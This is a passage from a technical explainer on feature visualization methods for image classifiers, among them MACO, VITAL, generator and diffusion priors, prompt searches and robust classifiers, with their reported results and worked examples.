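The weights favor slow waves whether or not the classifier depends on them. In the 20-pixel and 2-pixel example, the slow wave would grow as fast as the fast one even if it had only a hundredth of the fast wave's effect on the score. Large, smooth areas of color can therefore appear in the image even if they have little effect on the class score.

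#### The 2017 recipe

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined this approach with random alterations to make most of the images of GoogLeNet in *Feature Visualization*. They ran 2,560 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, in Fourier space with uncorrelated colors. At each step, they altered the image in this order:

1. Pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
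3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Zhu and Cangelosi used a similar search in Fourier space with random alterations, so these constraints also shaped their "ladybug" and "pineapple" images.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the 2017 recipe fails on newer networks however many alterations one adds. They used the recipe to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer and averaged the images' frequency spectra. The images had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do. The problem did not occur with older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

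Their method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude r from its phase φ and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}), with r fixed at its average over real photographs

MACO searches only over the image's phase, on the reasoning that people recognize objects mainly by phase. This halves the number of values to search and removes λ and the frequency weights. MACO runs for 256 steps and uses only two random alterations. It adds noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, and it enlarges a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average.

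Fel and colleagues made images for 500 classes on each of three networks, including FlexiViT, a transformer that accepts patches of different sizes. They compared MACO with the 2017 method and with a pixel search that used the same ten alterations. They measured how far each image lay from photographs of its class in the network's middle layers, and computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares whole sets of images by their activations in another network. Lower values are better for both. They also recorded how often six other classifiers gave the images the intended label, and the last two rows show the average.

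| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | 2017 method | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixel search | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | 2017 method | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Pixel search | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Recognized by other classifiers | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
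| | 2017 method | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO did better on every measure, though its lead in FID on ResNetV2 was small. It gives its images the frequency spectrum of an average photograph, which probably helps with the two distance measures, so recognition by other classifiers is stronger evidence.

The constraints made the images more legible but lowered the class score. On FlexiViT, removing the random crops and noise from MACO raised the average logit from 5.05 to 11.7, while FID worsened from 208 to 325. The 2017 method showed the same trade-off, with logits of 3.22 with random alterations and 12.4 without. The legible images are therefore not even approximately the inputs that most strongly drive the score.

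Because the magnitudes are fixed, the search can move a wave's crests but can't weaken the wave, so every image has the overall contrast and fine detail of an average photograph. The search can't produce a plain yellow square, even if one would get a very high "banana" score. Detail that doesn't help the class score still has to appear somewhere in the image. To help viewers ignore unimportant areas, Fel and colleagues average the pixel gradients over the whole search and make the parts with small averages transparent. They also acknowledge that showing a spurious feature the network relies on might require an image that departs from the natural spectrum.

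#### The human experiment

Fel and colleagues then tested whether the images help people predict what a network responds to. In each trial, a participant saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy with the higher class score. One square was placed where it lowered the score most, and the other covered a different object or another part of the same object. In a pilot with 42 people, the second square had often covered background, and people who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, so the researchers made the task harder.

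The main experiment had 57 trials per person, covering 19 classes on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Different groups saw images from the 2017 method, MACO images with the transparency, MACO images without it, or no images. The analysis covered 174 people and excluded 17 others who did significantly worse than chance.

Compared with people who saw no images, people who saw MACO images had about 2.0 times the odds of answering correctly when the images included transparency, and 2.5 times when they did not. The differences between the two MACO groups, and between the 2017 method and no images, were not statistically significant. No group saw real photographs with high scores, so the experiment could not show whether MACO images work better than such photographs.

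The vision transformer was the hardest network to interpret. The odds of a correct answer were 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 as for the transformer, and 1.4 times as high for VGG16. But this comparison pools all four groups, including people who saw no visualizations. Part of the difference may exist because the transformer's responses to covered photographs are harder to guess, whatever images people see beforehand.

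### VITAL: matching the activations of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, pick 50 training photographs of the class at random and search for an image whose activations have a similar distribution in several layers, instead of maximizing the class score. They match each channel separately, where a channel is the set of activations that one detector produces across all positions in the image.

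Suppose a channel has four positions, and the current image gives them the activations 3, 0, 5 and 1. The method sorts each photograph's four activations from lowest to highest and averages them rank by rank. If the averages are 0, 1, 2 and 4, the image's lowest activation should be 0, the next 1, and so on, so the targets for the four positions are 2, 0, 4 and 1. The average squared error is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and back-propagation shows how to change the pixels to reduce it. The method also uses jitter, total variation and a penalty on intense pixels.

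Matching the distribution of an image's activations to that of photographs discourages the repeated patterns common in other class visualizations. Twenty copies of a dog's eye, for example, would produce far more high activations in an "eye" channel than photographs do. But the error does not depend on where in the image the activations occur, so the parts of an object can end up in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues attribute the unrealistic structure of their "Persian cat" image to this loss of local detail. People also found complex scenes such as "ambulance" hard to interpret, and "scorpion" and "water snake" were unclear on one transformer.

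A more serious problem for interpretation is that the target activations include those caused by anything that often appears in the photographs. If many of the 50 cat photographs show sofas, the search will tend to draw sofas even if they do not affect the "cat" score. Görgün and colleagues demonstrate this with "agaric", a kind of mushroom. When they used layer-wise relevance propagation to weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the class score, the stem disappeared from the image, leaving mainly the cap and the color of the spores. They describe the choice of whether to use this weighting as a trade-off between images that people understand and faithfulness to the network's reasoning, and they leave it out of their main class visualizations.

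### CLIP, where a class is a sentence

To compare VITAL with other methods, Görgün and colleagues needed a judge that had played no part in making the images, and they chose CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together to match pictures with their captions. Each outputs a list of numbers (512 in the version they used), and the score of an image for a sentence is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

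score = f(x)·u / (‖f(x)‖ ‖u‖)

Here f(x) is the output for the image and u is the output for the text. CLIP can classify images without a final layer trained for classification. Görgün and colleagues put each label into 80 sentences, such as "a photo of a cat" for "cat", and averaged the text outputs for that label. The image gets the label whose average is most similar to f(x).

In CLIP, the text vector u takes the place of the class weight vector, but the score is a cosine, so it doesn't depend on the length of f(x). In the toy network, with activations (2, 1, 0) and cat weights (2, −1, 0), the cosine is 3 / (√5 × √5) = 0.6. Tripling the activations raises the cat logit from 3 to 9 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. A search on CLIP therefore can't raise the score by multiplying all the outputs by the same factor.

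Görgün and colleagues recorded how often CLIP's top label was the intended class. For comparison, they tested real photographs that each network had classified correctly.

| Images | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 70.6% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 2017 method | 6.7% | 4.9% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 3.9% | 17.5% |
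| VITAL | 66.6% | 58.7% | 63.5% | 68.2% | 56.0% |

CLIP recognized VITAL images nearly as well as photographs, and slightly better for one transformer. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL images higher and described them in words closer to the correct label. But VITAL starts from photographs of the class, so a high recognition rate is not evidence that the network itself contains such a complete picture of the object.

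MACO did much worse here than in the experiments by Fel and colleagues. ResNet50 itself gave the intended label to only 29% of the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues made from it, although the search had maximized the logit of that class. For "Maltese dog", its top label was "silky terrier", followed by "coral reef". In the earlier experiments, six other classifiers recognized 91% of the MACO images made from a ResNetV2. The two groups used different network versions, image sizes and numbers of classes. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap, but MACO's results seem to depend a lot on the setup.

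### Direct Ascent Synthesis: many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, search for images that match a sentence according to CLIP, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". They build each image from layers of different resolutions, from a single pixel (1 × 1) up to 224 × 224. They enlarge all the layers to full size and add them up:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

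where P_r is the layer with r × r pixels, and tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1, so the pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The search changes all the layers together.

A row of four pixels shows how this favors large structures. Suppose the image is the sum of a four-pixel layer and a one-pixel layer stretched across the row (leaving out the tanh). If the gradient is 1 at every pixel, the single value in the coarse layer has a gradient of 4. A step of size 1 raises every pixel by 5, with 1 coming from the fine layer and 4 from the coarse one. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, it adds up to zero in the coarse layer, and each pixel changes by only 1. Uniform changes therefore grow five times as fast as alternating ones.

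As in Fourier space, this changes the path the optimization takes but not its optima. The full-resolution layer alone can produce any image whose pixel values lie strictly between 0 and 1, including the noisiest fooling image. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method avoids such images.

The method runs 100 steps of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.2. At each step, it shifts the image by up to 56 pixels in each direction and adds random noise, averaging over 32 altered copies and three CLIP models. The power (squared magnitude) of the waves in the resulting image falls roughly as 1/frequency², as in photographs. MACO imposes an average photographic spectrum, but here the objective does not require one, although the layers clearly push the image toward it.

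Fort and Whitaker's ablation, which tests what each part of the method contributes, consists of three pictures. Plain pixel search gives the usual noise. Adding the random alterations and the three models gives some structure, but not a coherent picture. Adding the layers as well gives a recognizable scene. They also report that neither the layers nor the alterations are enough alone. They give no quality scores and no counts over many prompts, so this is much weaker evidence than the measurements for MACO. They conclude that classifiers contain hidden knowledge of how to generate images. The ablation only partly supports this, because some of the coherence comes from the layers, which impose a prior about scale.

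Using three models makes it harder to tell what any one of them has learned, since the search favors patterns that score well on all three. Fort and Whitaker found that a single model is enough and that adding the others improves quality only slightly. Some CLIP models gave poor images for no obvious reason.

The prompts contain hand-written constraints too. In many runs, Fort and Whitaker subtracted 0.3 times the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition", because the words of the prompt otherwise tended to appear in the image. They also added terms that favor the look of computer-rendered scenes and discourage several scenes stacked in one picture. These changes make the images more attractive, but written words raise CLIP's score. Finding the image that most strongly drives CLIP's score for "cat" would therefore require leaving out the text penalty, and the result might be an image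 containing the word "cat".

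## Constraints learned from real images: generators and diffusion models

Handwritten rules such as smoothness describe only a small part of what makes an image look like a photograph. A model trained on photographs can describe much more, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine it with a classifier:

p(x|c) = p(x) p(c|x) / p(c) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)

Here p(x|c) is the probability of image x among images of class c. The model of real images supplies p(x), and the classifier supplies p(c|x). The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and p(c) drops out because it is the same for every image. Suppose a plain yellow square gets a "banana" probability of 0.99 and a photograph of a banana gets 0.90. If the photograph is a million times as probable as the square under p(x), the product p(x)p(c|x) is about 900,000 times as large for the photograph.

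Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the pixels gives

∇log p(x|c) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(c|x)

The classifier contributes the gradient of the log-probability, so the natural objective here is the probability, not the logit. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) recommend the log-probability for this reason in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* and found that it worked well in their experiments.

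Older methods fit the same formula. A penalty of λ‖x‖² corresponds to p(x) proportional to exp(−λ‖x‖²), and using no prior is equivalent to assuming that every image is equally probable.

### Searching a generator's input code

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. If nearly all its images look realistic, a search over codes will find few unrealistic ones. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, applied this idea to classifiers as follows:

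1. Take CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, and cut it off after its first fully connected layer. For each photograph, the truncated network outputs 4,096 activations, which serve as the code.
2. Train a generator to turn these codes back into the original photographs. The training error measures how far the generated image is from the original, both in its pixels and in the activations of a middle layer. It also rises when a second network, the discriminator, can tell the generated images from real ones.
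3. Freeze the generator and feed its images to the classifier under study.
4. Start from some code y, generate the image G(y) and compute the class logit. Back-propagate from the logit to the pixels and on through the generator to the code.
5. Change the code to raise z_c(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, and repeat.

They set λ to 0.005. They also kept every number in the code between zero and three standard deviations of its values on real photographs, which improved the images substantially.

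Codes from the first fully connected layer worked best. Codes from convolutional layers usually gave repeated fragments, perhaps because each number in them affects only a small part of the image. The generator also worked on an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, although the generator itself was trained on ImageNet photographs. The images got worse as the classifier's design became less like CaffeNet, and those for a 50-layer ResNet were worse than those for GoogLeNet.

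Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was. The method therefore returns recognizable images with high scores, but not the highest scores a search could reach.

They take grass in an image made for "lawn mower" as a sign that the network uses grass as evidence. This does not follow if the generator tends to draw grass around lawn mowers. Suppose a generator has a single code number t and draws images with fur t, straight edges t/2 and no windows, because fur and straight edges appeared together in its training photographs. With the toy network's cat weights of 2, −1 and 0, the cat logit is 2t − t/2 = 1.5t. Raising t raises the logit, so the search adds straight edges along with the fur, although the classifier counts straight edges against "cat". Searching over the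 inputs directly would have removed the straight edges.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The generator method tends to return nearly the same image each time. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it gave close-ups of one or a few flowers against a green background, much like the nine training photographs with the highest scores. Random photographs of cardoons vary far more. Plug and Play Generative Networks are a successor meant to produce this variety. Nguyen and colleagues derive them from an update rule with three terms:

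x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(c|x) + noise of size ε₃

The ε₁ term makes the image more like a photograph of any subject, and the ε₂ term makes it more like class c, according to the classifier. The ε₃ term adds noise so that the search can produce different images. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ to zero gives the unconstrained search that finds fooling images.

To compute ∇log p(x), they use a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove random noise from its input. If σ is the size of the noise and R(x) is the cleaned-up image, then for small σ

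∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

For example, if σ = 0.1 and the autoencoder changes a pixel from 0.70 to 0.69, the estimate is −0.01 / 0.1² = −1, so darkening that pixel slightly would make the image more probable.

When the rule was applied directly to pixels, the images grew blurry and hardly changed over hundreds of steps. It worked better on the generator's codes. The best version cleans up a code by generating its image and running that image back through the truncated classifier. It uses ε₁ = 10⁻⁵ and ε₂ = 1. With ε₁ = 0, the search stayed on one image, and with a large ε₁ it drifted to images of no particular class.

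Noise of size 10⁻¹⁷, which hardly changes the codes, gave the best images. Nguyen and colleagues also trained this version without noise, so the denoising formula applies only loosely. In practice, the method is closer to a well-constrained search than to true sampling from p(x|c).

Inception, a separate ImageNet classifier, gave the intended label to 59.6% of the generated images, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. The best earlier generator of ImageNet classes reached 10.1%, with images half as wide and half as tall. The generated images were still less varied than photographs. The average similarity between two images of the same class was 0.23 on a standard scale, compared with 0.10 for photographs.

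Even a strong image prior did not eliminate fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some of the resulting images were unrecognizable, although the network gave the requested caption a high score. The researchers suggest that the captioning network is easy to fool.

### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. During training, the computer mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise,

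x_i = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level i rises, and a network learns to undo the mixing. Its output yields an estimate u of ∇log p(x_i), the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise and follows this estimate through lower and lower noise levels.

Classifier guidance adds the gradient from the classifier at every step, as Bayes' rule requires:

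∇log p(x_i|c) = ∇log p(x_i) + ∇log p(c|x_i)

An ordinary classifier has learned from clean photographs, so its output for a very noisy image is unreliable. Training a special classifier on noisy images avoids this, but it does not help someone who wants to study an existing network. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead apply the network to a prediction of the finished image. Each denoising step works like this:

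1. The diffusion model computes u from x_i and predicts the clean image x̂ = (x_i + (1 − a)u) / √a.
2. The computer moves x_i part of the way toward x̂ and adds a little fresh noise.
3. The network under study computes its score s(x̂). Back-propagation carries the gradient from the score through both networks to x_i, and the computer adds a multiple of this gradient to the result of step 2.

For a single pixel with a = 0.25, x_i = 1 and u = −0.8, the predicted clean value is (1 − 0.75 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.8. If we treat u as fixed, x̂ rises by 2 for each unit of x_i. If the score rises by 3 for each unit of x̂, its gradient with respect to x_i is 3 × 2 = 6, and guidance adds the chosen multiple of that gradient.

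The choice of score affects how much of the image comes from the classifier. If the classifier becomes certain halfway through denoising, the gradient of the log-probability shrinks and the diffusion model adds the remaining detail almost on its own. With a logit as the score, the classifier's gradient would continue to influence the image.

### Searching for a prompt

With a text-to-image model, one can search for a description instead of an image. In *DiffExplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) look for a text prompt whose generated images a classifier assigns to a chosen class. A text encoder represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers. DiffExplainer adjusts some of these lists by following the gradient of the log-probability back through the classifier, the diffusion model and the text encoder. Each update starts from new random noise, so the prompt has to work for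 many images. The diffusion model needs fewer than ten denoising steps, which keeps the computation manageable.

Part of the prompt can be fixed text such as "a texture of", which restricts the search to textures. But the adjustable lists don't have to match real words, so nobody can read the resulting prompt. The search was also unstable, and some random starting points produced unclear images.

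*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over real words. The language model BERT fills in the blanks of a sentence, and the search adjusts extra inputs that influence which words it picks. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then generates an image from the sentence. The gradient of the log-probability was too weak to learn from by the time it reached BERT through these networks. DEXTER therefore also trains the extra inputs to make BERT predict the best words found so far. Without this second target, the average score for multi-word prompts fell from 75.43 to 11.83.

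The table shows the average number of images, out of 100 generated per class, that activated the intended class. The test covered 30 ImageNet classes. For 15 of them, people had judged that the classifier's most important penultimate activations respond to the object itself. For the other 15, they had judged that these activations respond to things that accompany the object.

| Source of the prompt | Classes that rely on the object | Classes that rely on its surroundings |
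|---|---|---|
| DEXTER | 87.86 | 63.00 |
| Class name alone | 86.40 | 43.06 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 78.53 | 41.20 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 47.66 | 33.20 |

Prompting with the class name alone shows how strongly Stable Diffusion's default image of the class activates the classifier. Searching adds almost nothing when the classifier relies on the object, but finds features that the name does not supply when it relies on the surroundings, although the results vary widely between classes. The DiffExplainer row uses captions, whereas DiffExplainer's own search does not require readable text, so the comparison may understate the method's performance.

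#### Proposing concepts without gradients

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given a list of concepts with their scores so far and proposes a new one. A text-to-image model generates five images of the new concept, and the concept's score is the average activation of the unit under study on those images. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts. The method needs only the unit's activations, so it can use image generators that would be too large for back-propagation.

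One example used a unit from a ResNet-50 trained to classify scenes. The initial list contained "pool table" with a score of 0.88, "dumbbell" with 0.72 and "barbell" with 0.62. The language model first tried "parallel bars" (0.35) and "flat surface" (0.11), then "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. None of the seven later proposals scored higher, and the summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the search had settled on weightlifting and neglected other things that might activate the unit.

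They tested LINE on 100 units from each of six networks, measuring how often a generated image of the chosen concept activated the unit more than a random photograph did. The average was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier method and 0.5 for chance. Because LINE itself uses generated images, which could favor it here, they also correlated each unit's activation on real photographs with how well a separate image-and-text model judged each photograph to match the concept. LINE still had the highest average correlation, but it was only about 0.047, against 0.041 for the next best method. A concept can therefore activate a unit strongly and still explain very little of the unit's behavior across ordinary photographs.

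LINE's images also produced higher activations than DEXTER's on average, though often lower than DiffExplainer's. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute DiffExplainer's high activations to visual artifacts that a gradient search can exploit. All these tests used units inside the networks. The procedure would be the same for a class logit, but Zaigrajew and colleagues did not measure how well it works there.

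### Sampling instead of seeking one maximum

Even with a good model of real images, the image that maximizes a score may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but in practice nearly every sequence has about 600 heads. An image has far more than 1,000 numbers, and the one that maximizes a score can likewise have every favorable feature at once, at a strength that hardly any real photograph has.

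Zhou and colleagues therefore propose drawing many images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where s is the score under study and β sets how strongly it counts. They prove that, among all distributions with the same average score, this one is closest to the distribution of real images (as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). Statisticians call q a tilted version of p. If s is the log-probability of a class and β = 1, q is p(x)p(c|x) again, up to a constant factor, so Bayes' rule is a special case.

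For example, suppose there are only three kinds of images, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and scores of 0, 2 and 4. With β = 1, their probabilities become 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. With β = 2, they become 0.03, 0.14 and 0.84. The highest-scoring kind becomes more common as β grows, but the sample still includes the others, so you can also see images with moderate scores. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the highest-scoring kind approaches 1.

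Zhou and colleagues draw such images with the guided diffusion procedure described above, including β in the multiplier on the gradient. They tested it on DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels, using internal features as the scores instead of class logits. They extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

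For 100 of these features, they compared their images with those from MACO and DiffExplainer, adjusting each method to reach a similar activation. Four people and two language models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced it. The people's average ratings were 2.92 for the new method, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. These ratings do not measure faithfulness or show whether the images help anyone predict what DINOv3 does.

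Zhou and colleagues argue that prompt searches do badly here because a prompt can reach only images that text can describe, and many internal features are hard to describe in words. Class scores usually correspond to a name, so prompt searches may be at less of a disadvantage for them. Zhou and colleagues also concede that a model of natural images can miss evidence that the network uses but that no natural image contains.

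### Whose knowledge does the image show?

The main objection to all these methods is that a realistic image may reflect what the generator has learned about a class rather than what the classifier has learned. A diffusion model can produce a convincing cat with whiskers, paws and a tail even if the classifier's cat score depends only on fur.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this objection by changing the classifier and keeping the generator. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them the ordinary ImageNet classes and half the same classes with altered photographs. For one network, they cut each altered photograph into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random. For another they swapped the color channels, and for the third they blurred the image. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out detail for the altered classes, and normal-looking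 objects for the ordinary ones.

So the classifier can override the generator's bias toward whole, sharp, naturally colored objects. But the classifiers in this experiment had to distinguish an ordinary robin from a cut-up robin, so they had to learn how the parts are arranged. An ordinary ImageNet classifier isn't trained to do this, so the experiment does not show that the whole objects in its class visualizations come from the classifier.

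For some classes, such as "tabby cat" and "school bus", the generated images showed no whole object. Only 3% of the tabby photographs and 2% of the school bus photographs showed the object in a standard view. Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views of these and three other classes into separate classes and retrained the network. The same generator then drew a tabby standing and facing the viewer, and an entire bus with wheels and windows. The generator was therefore not the reason the original images lacked whole objects, since it could draw them when the classifier had learned them.

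Different priors can also give very different images for the same classifier. For CaffeNet's "bee" class, the 2016 generator produced bees, while DiffExplainer produced flowers. For "dog sled", the generator produced the sled, while DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees without one. For "flagpole", DiffExplainer produced the American flag. Pennisi and colleagues conclude that the generator can hide a classifier's reliance on an object's surroundings, because it produces objects like those in its training photographs. They compared the images by eye. Testing whether CaffeNet depends more on the flowers or the bee would also require comparing its scores for the two images and for photographs of bees without flowers.

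A stronger test uses a bias that researchers introduced deliberately. Pennisi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to guess people's ages from photographs in which each age range contained only one ethnic group. DiffExplainer's images for each age range showed faces of the corresponding group. A general-purpose diffusion model has no reason to link ages with ethnic groups in this way, so the link must have come from the classifier. However, the bias was as extreme as possible, so the test does not show whether the method would reveal a weaker one.

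Carnemolla and colleagues tested a less extreme bias, in photographs of celebrities in which few of the blond people are men. An ordinary classifier for blond hair was right for only 47.7% of the group it handled worst. They picked out the neglected photographs using the words that DEXTER found, then retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose to 91.3%, slightly above the 90.4% of the best competing method, which needed training data to find the bias. BERT may have associated blond hair with women even without the search, so some of the improvement may be due to BERT.

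Replacing the generator can separate its style from what the network responds to. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with three image generators on the same 100 units. The images ranged from photographic to stylized, depending on the generator. Activations did not differ significantly between Stable Diffusion XL and the newer FLUX, but were lower with an older version of Stable Diffusion. An object that appears with every generator is more likely to matter to the network, unless the generators share biases from training on similar images.

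Zaigrajew and colleagues also took real photographs that strongly activated a unit and used an image-editing model to remove the object that LINE had named. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding unit's activation close to zero. The editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed other parts of the photograph, so someone has to check the results by hand.

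## Classifiers trained so that the search draws the object

Gradient ascent raises the class score by adding faint noise to an image. If researchers train the classifier so that such noise hardly affects the score, the search has to make visible changes, and it may draw the object without help from a generator. Ilyas and colleagues favored this approach over image priors.

### Adversarial training

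Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average error on the training photographs. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error after the worst small change to each photograph. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, write this objective as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

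Here x is a photograph, y is its label, L is the cross-entropy, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. One common limit lets every pixel value change by up to 4/255. Another caps the norm of the whole change, often at 3.0, which is about 2/255 per value if the change spreads evenly over all 150,528 of them. For each batch of photographs, the computer does the following:

1. It freezes the weights and takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the error. If the change exceeds the limit after a step, the computer shrinks it back. This procedure is projected gradient descent.
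2. It keeps the original labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed photographs.

With three steps on the pixels, each update needs four backward passes instead of one.

Suppose cats differ from dogs in two ways. A faint texture makes each of 1,000 pixels brighter by 0.01 in cat photographs and darker by 0.01 in dog photographs. A bold marking does the same to 20 pixels, but by 0.5. The changes in either pattern add up to 10 for a cat and −10 for a dog, so an ordinary classifier can use both. If each pixel can then be changed by up to 0.02, the worst change lowers a cat's texture total by 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, to −10, but lowers its marking total by only 0.4, to 9.6. The texture now indicates the wrong class, so training on images changed this way reduces its weight. In a search for a high cat score, drawing the marking then raises the score much more than drawing the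 texture does.

Adversarial training only constrains the classifier near the training photographs, and a class visualization usually ends up much further away. It is unsettled why the gradients of robust classifiers still look like parts of objects at that distance. *MAGIC* (Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) mentions two competing explanations. One is that adversarial training makes the network learn higher-level features, from which the input is easier to reconstruct. The other is that it keeps the gradients close to the directions in which real images vary.

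### Images from one robust ResNet-50

Santurkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet with default settings, then searched for class images without using smoothness penalties, random shifts or a generator. To make an image of class c, they drew a starting image from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the photographs of that class. They then followed the gradient of the log-probability of class c, which lowers the cross-entropy, while keeping the image within a fixed distance of its starting point.

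People can recognize the objects in the results, and different starting images give different results. But the starting distribution is a simple image prior that captures the typical colors of the class and how pixel values vary together, though not the outline of an object that appears in different places. The search can move only a limited distance, so some of the color and layout may come from the starting image rather than the classifier.

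The same classifier could fill in missing parts of photographs and turn rough sketches of animals into more realistic pictures. Robust classifiers trained on pairs of categories could turn apples into oranges and summer scenes into winter ones. With a robust classifier trained only to tell horses from zebras, the search did not produce a meaningful change from one animal to the other, because the classifier had relied on the background. Adversarial training discourages the use of faint patterns, but a classifier can still use easily visible background features, such as grass, as evidence.

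#### Two measures that disagreed

Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of their images in two ways, both of which use the ImageNet classifier Inception. The Inception Score is

exp( average over images x of Σ_c p(c|x) log [p(c|x) / p(c)] )

where p(c|x) is Inception's probability for class c given a generated image, and p(c) is its average over all the generated images. The score is high if Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With two equally common classes, the score is 2 if Inception is always certain, 1.44 if it always gives its top class a probability of 0.9, and 1 if it can't tell the classes apart. The maximum for ImageNet is 1,000, which a generator could reach by producing the same image of each class over and over.

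The other measure is the FID. It uses the averages μ and covariances Σ of Inception's penultimate activations for the real images (r) and generated images (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + trace(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^{1/2})

For a single activation, the FID is the squared difference between the averages for real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If the activation has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on real images, and 1.2 and 0.2 on generated images, the FID is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Too little variety in the generated images therefore makes the FID worse even if their average is right.

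On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images had an Inception Score of 259.0, higher than the 233.1 of BigGAN, the leading ImageNet generator at the time, but lower than the 331.9 of real photographs. Their FID was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. On CIFAR-10, even their Inception Score was worse than BigGAN's, at 7.5 against 9.22.

Santurkar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which often work on other networks too. Inception therefore labels them confidently, which raises their Inception Score. BigGAN learned to produce images that a second network could not tell from photographs, so its images match real ones more closely in their activations. The FID is the better guide to realism here, but the high Inception Score shows that an ordinary classifier responds strongly to the patterns a robust one produces. The robust ResNet-50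 was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so a classifier can classify photographs poorly and still yield recognizable images of its classes.

### Robust classifiers as guides for diffusion models

Classifier guidance needs a classifier that can handle noisy images. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, trained one adversarially by adding a random amount of noise to each photograph and then searching for a small change that would mislead the classifier. They stopped each search as soon as the classifier made a mistake, because a full attack on a very noisy image could overwhelm the network early in training.

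| Guidance (ImageNet, 128 × 128 pixels) | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover. People who compared pairs of images made from the same random seed preferred those made with the robust classifier. But the robust classifier improves FID only slightly over the ordinary one, and the diffusion model already received the class label as an input. Stronger guidance from an ordinary classifier also tends to make images more realistic but less varied, so precision and recall alone do not show that the robust classifier's gradient points in a better direction.

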